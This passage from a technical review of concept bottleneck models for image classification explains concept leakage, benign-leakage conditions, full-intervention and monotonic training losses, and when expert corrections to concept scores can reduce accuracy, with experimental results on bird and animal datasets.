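| Minimal CBM | Variation among images with the same concept value | The developer accepts lower accuracy if the list is incomplete | Leakage that survives a weak penalty or varied images |
| GlanceNet | The label predictor sees only the concept part, and only for familiar images | The network can separate the underlying factors | Leakage on familiar images when separation fails |
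| Tree with soft leaves | Soft scores enter only at marked leaves | Users will treat those leaves with more caution | Leaked information still decides some answers |
| Fixed links | Only chosen concepts can affect each label | The developer knows the right links | Extra information inside a permitted score |

Developers can combine these methods with the limits on concepts per class described earlier, or with training on corrected concepts, which changes how a model responds to an intervention. None of the methods in the table reliably detects a proxy that matches its concept throughout the training data. For example, the "grade" score that tracks blue ink still works as a hard score and satisfies the minimality penalty.

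None of them supplies a missing concept either. If the scores depend on the image only through the true listed concepts, then

I(Y;Ĉ) ≤ I(Y;C),

and no label predictor can get more from the scores than the list already contains. Nor does a clean score stop the label predictor from using one concept in place of another. In the A + 2U example, even a perfectly minimal score for A still gets the inflated weight of 2.6.

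A restriction can turn hidden leakage into a visible loss of accuracy, which shows that the concept list needs revision. Ragkousis and Parbhoo suggest searching for new concepts in the leaves that the tree cannot usefully split any further. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding an unnamed variable for the missing information, which amounts to a side channel.

In the second version of their clothing task, Kalampalikis and colleagues added three concepts describing the season in which people wear each garment. This raised the accuracy of a predictor given the true concept values from 60% to 100%. CREAM without its side channel rose from 57.1% to 92.3%, and the autoregressive and stochastic models both rose above 90%. The ordinary CBM, which had been using leaked information to make up for the missing concepts, gained less than one percentage point.

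## Whether some leakage is harmless or necessary

On the clothing task with eight concepts, hard scores removed the leakage but cut accuracy from 91% to less than 60%. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks this loss is too large and argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

### Why an accurate model might have to leak

He starts from the claim that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. Labelling many concepts for every image is expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. Lists written by language models don't solve this, since models that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. This approach also needs a foundation model that understands the field, which may not exist for specialised tasks.

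He then assumes, citing user studies, that users won't accept a large loss of accuracy in return for a clearer explanation. If so, the label predictor needs information from the image that even perfect concept scores would lack. He counts any such information as leakage, so an accurate model with an incomplete list of concepts has to leak.

The conclusion depends on the concept list staying fixed, since adding three concepts took several low-leakage models above 90% on the clothing task. The dispute is also partly about the definition of leakage, because Kalampalikis and colleagues don't count a side channel as leakage.

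### Two conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign only if it meets two conditions. These require splitting each concept's representation into the part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, and a residual, Rᵢ. In a model with a side channel, the residual is the side channel.

**Sufficiency** means that the residuals contain all the label information in the image that the true concepts lack:

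I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C).

**Localisation** means that the part a correction changes contributes as much label information as the true concept does:

I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −i means all the concepts except i.

Suppose a model must tell crows, cormorants and gulls apart, its only listed concept is "black wing", and its wing score is always right. The score provides 0.92 bits of information about the species, leaving 0.67 bits for the side channel to supply. The table compares four possible side channels.

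| Side channel carries | Bits it adds to the wing score | Bits the wing score adds to it | Sufficient | Localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the photograph | 0 | 0.92 | No | Yes |
| The species | 0.67 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Beak shape | 0.67 | 0.67 | Yes | Short by 0.25 bits |
| Beak shape for black-winged birds, and whether the bird faces left for gulls | 0.67 | 0.92 | Yes | Yes |

If the side channel carries the species, the label predictor doesn't need the wing score, and correcting that score may have no effect. Beak shape is the natural choice for the side channel because it is the missing concept, but it doesn't give exact localisation. Only crows have straight beaks, so beak shape reveals something about the wing. The odd side channel in the last row avoids this because it carries no information about the wing. The definition requires only approximate equality and doesn't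 specify a tolerance.

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that benign leakage doesn't guarantee that corrections will help, because the label predictor might still ignore the concept scores. But he thinks a model needs benign leakage to be both accurate and responsive to corrections.

### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, he adds a loss to joint training. For each training image, the developer sets every listed concept to its true value and measures the error in the label:

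full-intervention loss = average of task loss(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Here g(x | C := c) is the representation after the correction. Marcou and colleagues used such a loss in their model with a side channel. Independent training, which uses only true concept values, is the extreme case. Training for concept embedding models (CEMs) approximates the same loss by correcting a random subset of concepts each time. Adding the full loss to a CEM increased training time by about 10%.

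The loss encourages sufficiency for a simple reason. If a correction supplies the true concepts C and leaves the residual R alone, the lowest possible cross-entropy is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The data fix the first term on the right, so the encoder can lower the loss only by putting more of the missing label information into R. This assumes that the label predictor is flexible enough to use that information and that correcting concepts doesn't erase it. The second assumption fails in an ordinary CBM, where each concept is a single number that a correction overwrites.

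The same argument doesn't establish localisation, because in the bird example the last three side channels can all bring the full-intervention loss to zero, including the one that carries the species. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that training will usually avoid that solution because neural networks tend to learn simpler ones. When a correction already supplies the wing colour, the encoder has less to learn if it encodes only what is missing.

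He tested this idea on an otherwise ordinary network with no concept loss. During training, he set 22 units in its second-to-last layer to the true values of 22 concepts and applied the full-intervention loss. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the units came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. That is well above the 0.5 expected by chance but below the 0.94 of models trained on concept labels, so the loss encourages localisation but does not ensure it.

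### The test with 22 bird concepts

For his main test, Espinosa Zarlenga kept seven of CUB's 28 concept groups, or 22 concepts. He compared an independently trained CBM, which he treats as nearly free of leakage, with a hybrid model that also had 500 unnamed activations.

| | Independent CBM | Hybrid with full-intervention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy, no corrections | 47.61% | 73.31% |
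| Average concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Top five weights shared with an independent CBM | 4.45 | 4.31 |

The hybrid was 26 points more accurate and detected the concepts about equally well. After several corrections, it was also more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected.

The last row compares the inputs each model weights most heavily. For each species, he listed the five largest weights in the label predictor and counted how many appeared on both models' lists. The hybrid shared 4.31 of five with the independent model, almost as many as two independent models trained from different random starting points shared with each other. Five activations chosen at random from the hybrid's 522 would share about 0.05. A hybrid trained without the extra loss shared 2.01, so the loss made the named concepts more prominent.

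But the largest weights don't show how much of a prediction comes from the named concepts. Suppose the five largest weights are all 2 and belong to concepts with scores between 0 and 1. Together, those concepts add at most 10 points to a species' score. If the 500 unnamed activations have weights of 0.1 and values of 1, they add 50. Giving the model the concepts from a different image, as Zabounidis and colleagues did, would be a better test of how much it depends on the named concepts.

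The result also depends on the side channel not memorising the training images. On a scene dataset with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga switched off a random 75% of the unnamed activations during training to prevent memorisation.

### Can a user reconstruct the prediction?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most claims that leakage reduces interpretability are unfalsifiable because they include no definition of interpretability. On the usual measures, including concept accuracy and the response to corrections, his hybrid model does at least as well as the independent model.

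This is a fair reply to vague claims, but one objection he discusses is more specific. A user who sees only the concept scores can't fully reconstruct a prediction that partly depends on unnamed activations. Researchers can test this by computing an answer from the displayed scores and their weights, then counting how often it matches the model's answer. The two would always match for the independent CBM. For the hybrid, mismatches would show how often the unnamed activations change the answer.

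He responds that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete, even if it doesn't leak. This confuses the model's prediction with the correct label. In the example where the target is A + 2U and only A is listed, a model without leakage predicts 2.6A. A user can reconstruct that prediction exactly, although most of the weight on A really reflects U. A model with a side channel might give A its proper weight of 1, but the user then can't see where the rest of the prediction comes from. **The model without leakage gives a complete account of its own calculation and a misleading account of the task, while the leaky model may do the reverse.**

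His stronger point is that a partial explanation of a usually correct answer can be more useful than a complete explanation of an answer that is wrong more than half the time. That may be true for a birdwatcher identifying a species, but someone who must check that a decision didn't depend on a forbidden factor has more reason to insist on a complete explanation, because the side channel could carry that factor.

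### When the images change

Leaked information can become harmful when a model receives images unlike those it was trained on. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when an expert corrects a model's concepts on such images. Its example is a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read.

In an ordinary CBM, correcting a concept sets its score to a constant. Once an expert has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives the same input whether the image is clear or noisy. In a CEM, a correction selects the vector for "present" or "absent", but the encoder computed both vectors from the noisy image. The noise can therefore still affect the prediction after the expert has corrected every concept, which the researchers call leakage poisoning.

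They trained models on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. The table gives species accuracy on CUB with 22 concepts.

| Model | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 56.5% | 79.6% | 5.4% | 79.6% |
| Hybrid CBM | 72.1% | 87.5% | 4.8% | 24.3% |
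| CEM | 74.4% | 92.1% | 6.8% | 44.6% |
| MixCEM | 74.6% | 96.6% | 11.6% | 90.4% |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose that a corrected model should never do worse than a predictor given only the true concepts and no image. That predictor was 87.6% accurate. On noisy images, the hybrid was 63 percentage points less accurate than this, and the CEM was 43 points less accurate.

MixCEM is the researchers' own model. It gives each concept two fixed vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", which are the same for every image. It then adds an image-dependent vector to each, scaled by the model's confidence in the concept:

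vector = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × image-dependent vector,

where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its entropy in bits. At a probability of 0.99, the model keeps 92% of the image-dependent vector. At 0.9 it keeps 53%, and at 0.5 it keeps none. Noise tends to make the concept predictions less certain, which reduces the leak when it is most likely to do harm.

Training also includes a loss for predicting the label from only the true concepts and the fixed vectors. This loss is stricter than the full-intervention loss, which leaves the leaked information available. The researchers also drop image-dependent vectors at random during training so that the label predictor learns to predict without them.

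On the AwA2 animal photographs, MixCEM with all nine concepts corrected was 98.5% accurate on clean images and 83.7% accurate on noisy ones. The concepts alone allow only 76.4%, so the model probably still got some useful information from the noisy images. On the same task, an ordinary CBM's accuracy on clean images fell from 76.3% to 69.6% when all its concepts were corrected, as one would expect if the corrections erased useful leaked information.

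MixCEM did not always meet the researchers' standard on two other datasets, and they attribute this to noisy concept labels. Most of its benefit also depends on an expert's corrections. Without them, it identified only 11.6% of the birds in the noisy images. The expert cannot correct a concept if the image is too degraded to recognise it. The confidence scaling will also keep most of the leak when the model is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image.

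In his 2026 defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about changed data are legitimate. The full-intervention loss is defined as an average over training images, so it offers no protection against such changes.

### A correction that makes the answer worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) later showed that the two conditions for benign leakage don't make corrections safe. It defines intervention harm as the average task loss after correcting a set of concepts, minus the loss before any corrections. A positive value means that giving the model the true concept values made it worse at its task.

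They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. Their proof uses a listed concept C and an unlisted concept U, which are independent and each present half the time. Suppose the label is C + 10U and the encoder gets C wrong in 1% of cases. The side channel records whether U differs from the model's score for C, rather than U itself, and the label predictor recovers U by comparing that record with the score.

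The table follows one case in which C is present, U is absent and the encoder has missed C.

| | True value | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Side channel: does U differ from the score? | n/a | No | No |
| U, as worked out by the label predictor | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Label | 1 | 0 | 11 |

The side channel still describes the old score after someone corrects C, so the label predictor computes the label as if U were present too, and an error of 1 becomes an error of 10. Over all cases, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1.00. If the label were C + 1,000U, it would rise to 10,000.

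Sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits out of 1 in this example. Localisation holds exactly, because C provides 1 bit about the label, and so does the model's score once the side channel is known. Localisation only compares amounts of information, so it holds even though the label predictor also uses the score to decode U.

The theorem shows that the two conditions are not a guarantee, but it doesn't prove that the full-intervention loss fails. That loss would favour a side channel that carries U directly, since correcting C would then bring the error to zero. Experiments are needed to determine whether the loss prevents harm in practice.

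### Correcting only some of the concepts

The full-intervention loss measures error only when every concept is correct, but a user is unlikely to check 50 concepts. Suppose the label is A + B, and the encoder's score for A is 1 too high while its score for B is 1 too low. The errors cancel, so the prediction is right. Correcting A alone makes it wrong by 1, and correcting B as well makes it right again. If the two errors usually occur together, correcting just one will make predictions worse on average.

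Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse:

monotonic loss = average of max(0, task loss after one more correction − task loss before it).

With squared error, correcting A first in the example with A and B incurs a penalty of 1, and correcting B afterwards incurs none. There are too many sequences of corrections to check them all, so training samples a few corrections at random for each batch of images. The monotonic loss can change the side channel and the label predictor, but not the concept scores. Otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by making its concept predictions less accurate.

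They first tested the two losses on simulated data with five listed concepts, where they could check all 120 orders of correcting the concepts. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a state worse than no correction. The full-intervention loss mainly reduced the harm after all five corrections, while the monotonic loss mainly reduced the harm at the earlier steps. When the label depended more on unlisted concepts, harmful orders became more common, but the worst harm from correcting only some of the concepts did not increase.

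The CUB experiment used 80 lists of 50 concepts, with hybrid models trained on each list and the concepts then corrected in 512 random orders. Without either extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198. With the full-intervention loss, correcting them all lowered it by 0.0019, but most orders still passed through a harmful state.

| | Full-intervention loss | Both losses |
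|---|---|---|
| Orders that pass through a harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest rise in task loss along the way | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Species accuracy, no corrections | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean squared error of concept scores | 0.156 | 0.146 |

The second row averages the worst state found for each list. The harm is frequent but very small. A rise of 0.0054 in the loss is the same as lowering the probability of the right species from 50% to 49.7%, and a rise of 0.0004 lowers it to 49.98%. The researchers counted an order as harmful if the loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any point, so the 91.2% includes changes too small for any user to notice.

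These averages could hide seriously worse predictions on individual images. If a correction lowers the loss by 0.1 on 90% of images and raises it by 0.9 on the other 10%, the average doesn't change. The true worst state could also be worse than the one in the table, because 512 orders cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of 50 corrections.

The benefits were tiny too. With the full-intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts improved the average loss by only 0.0019, equivalent to raising a probability of 50% to 50.1%. This may be partly because the corrections came from CUB's noisy labels for individual photographs, while Espinosa Zarlenga's earlier test used the cleaned-up labels. The models may also have relied mostly on their side channels. A model that ignored its concepts completely would have no intervention harm and no monotonic loss, so low harm is useful only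 if corrections also improve the answer.

### What neither loss solves

Even with both losses, about half of the correction orders on CUB passed through a state that was slightly worse than no correction. Verghese and colleagues point out that users don't correct concepts in random order, so the orders they choose could cause more or less harm. Some of the intermediate states are also implausible. If a user marks a wing as black while the model still gives "white wing" a high score, the label predictor receives a combination that may never have appeared in training.

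Localisation remains hard to check. Espinosa Zarlenga says estimating it is probably intractable for large representations, and he calls for a measure of benign leakage that works for any kind of model. Based on the example with C and U, such a measure would have to detect both how much information the concept score and the side channel each carry and how the label predictor combines them.
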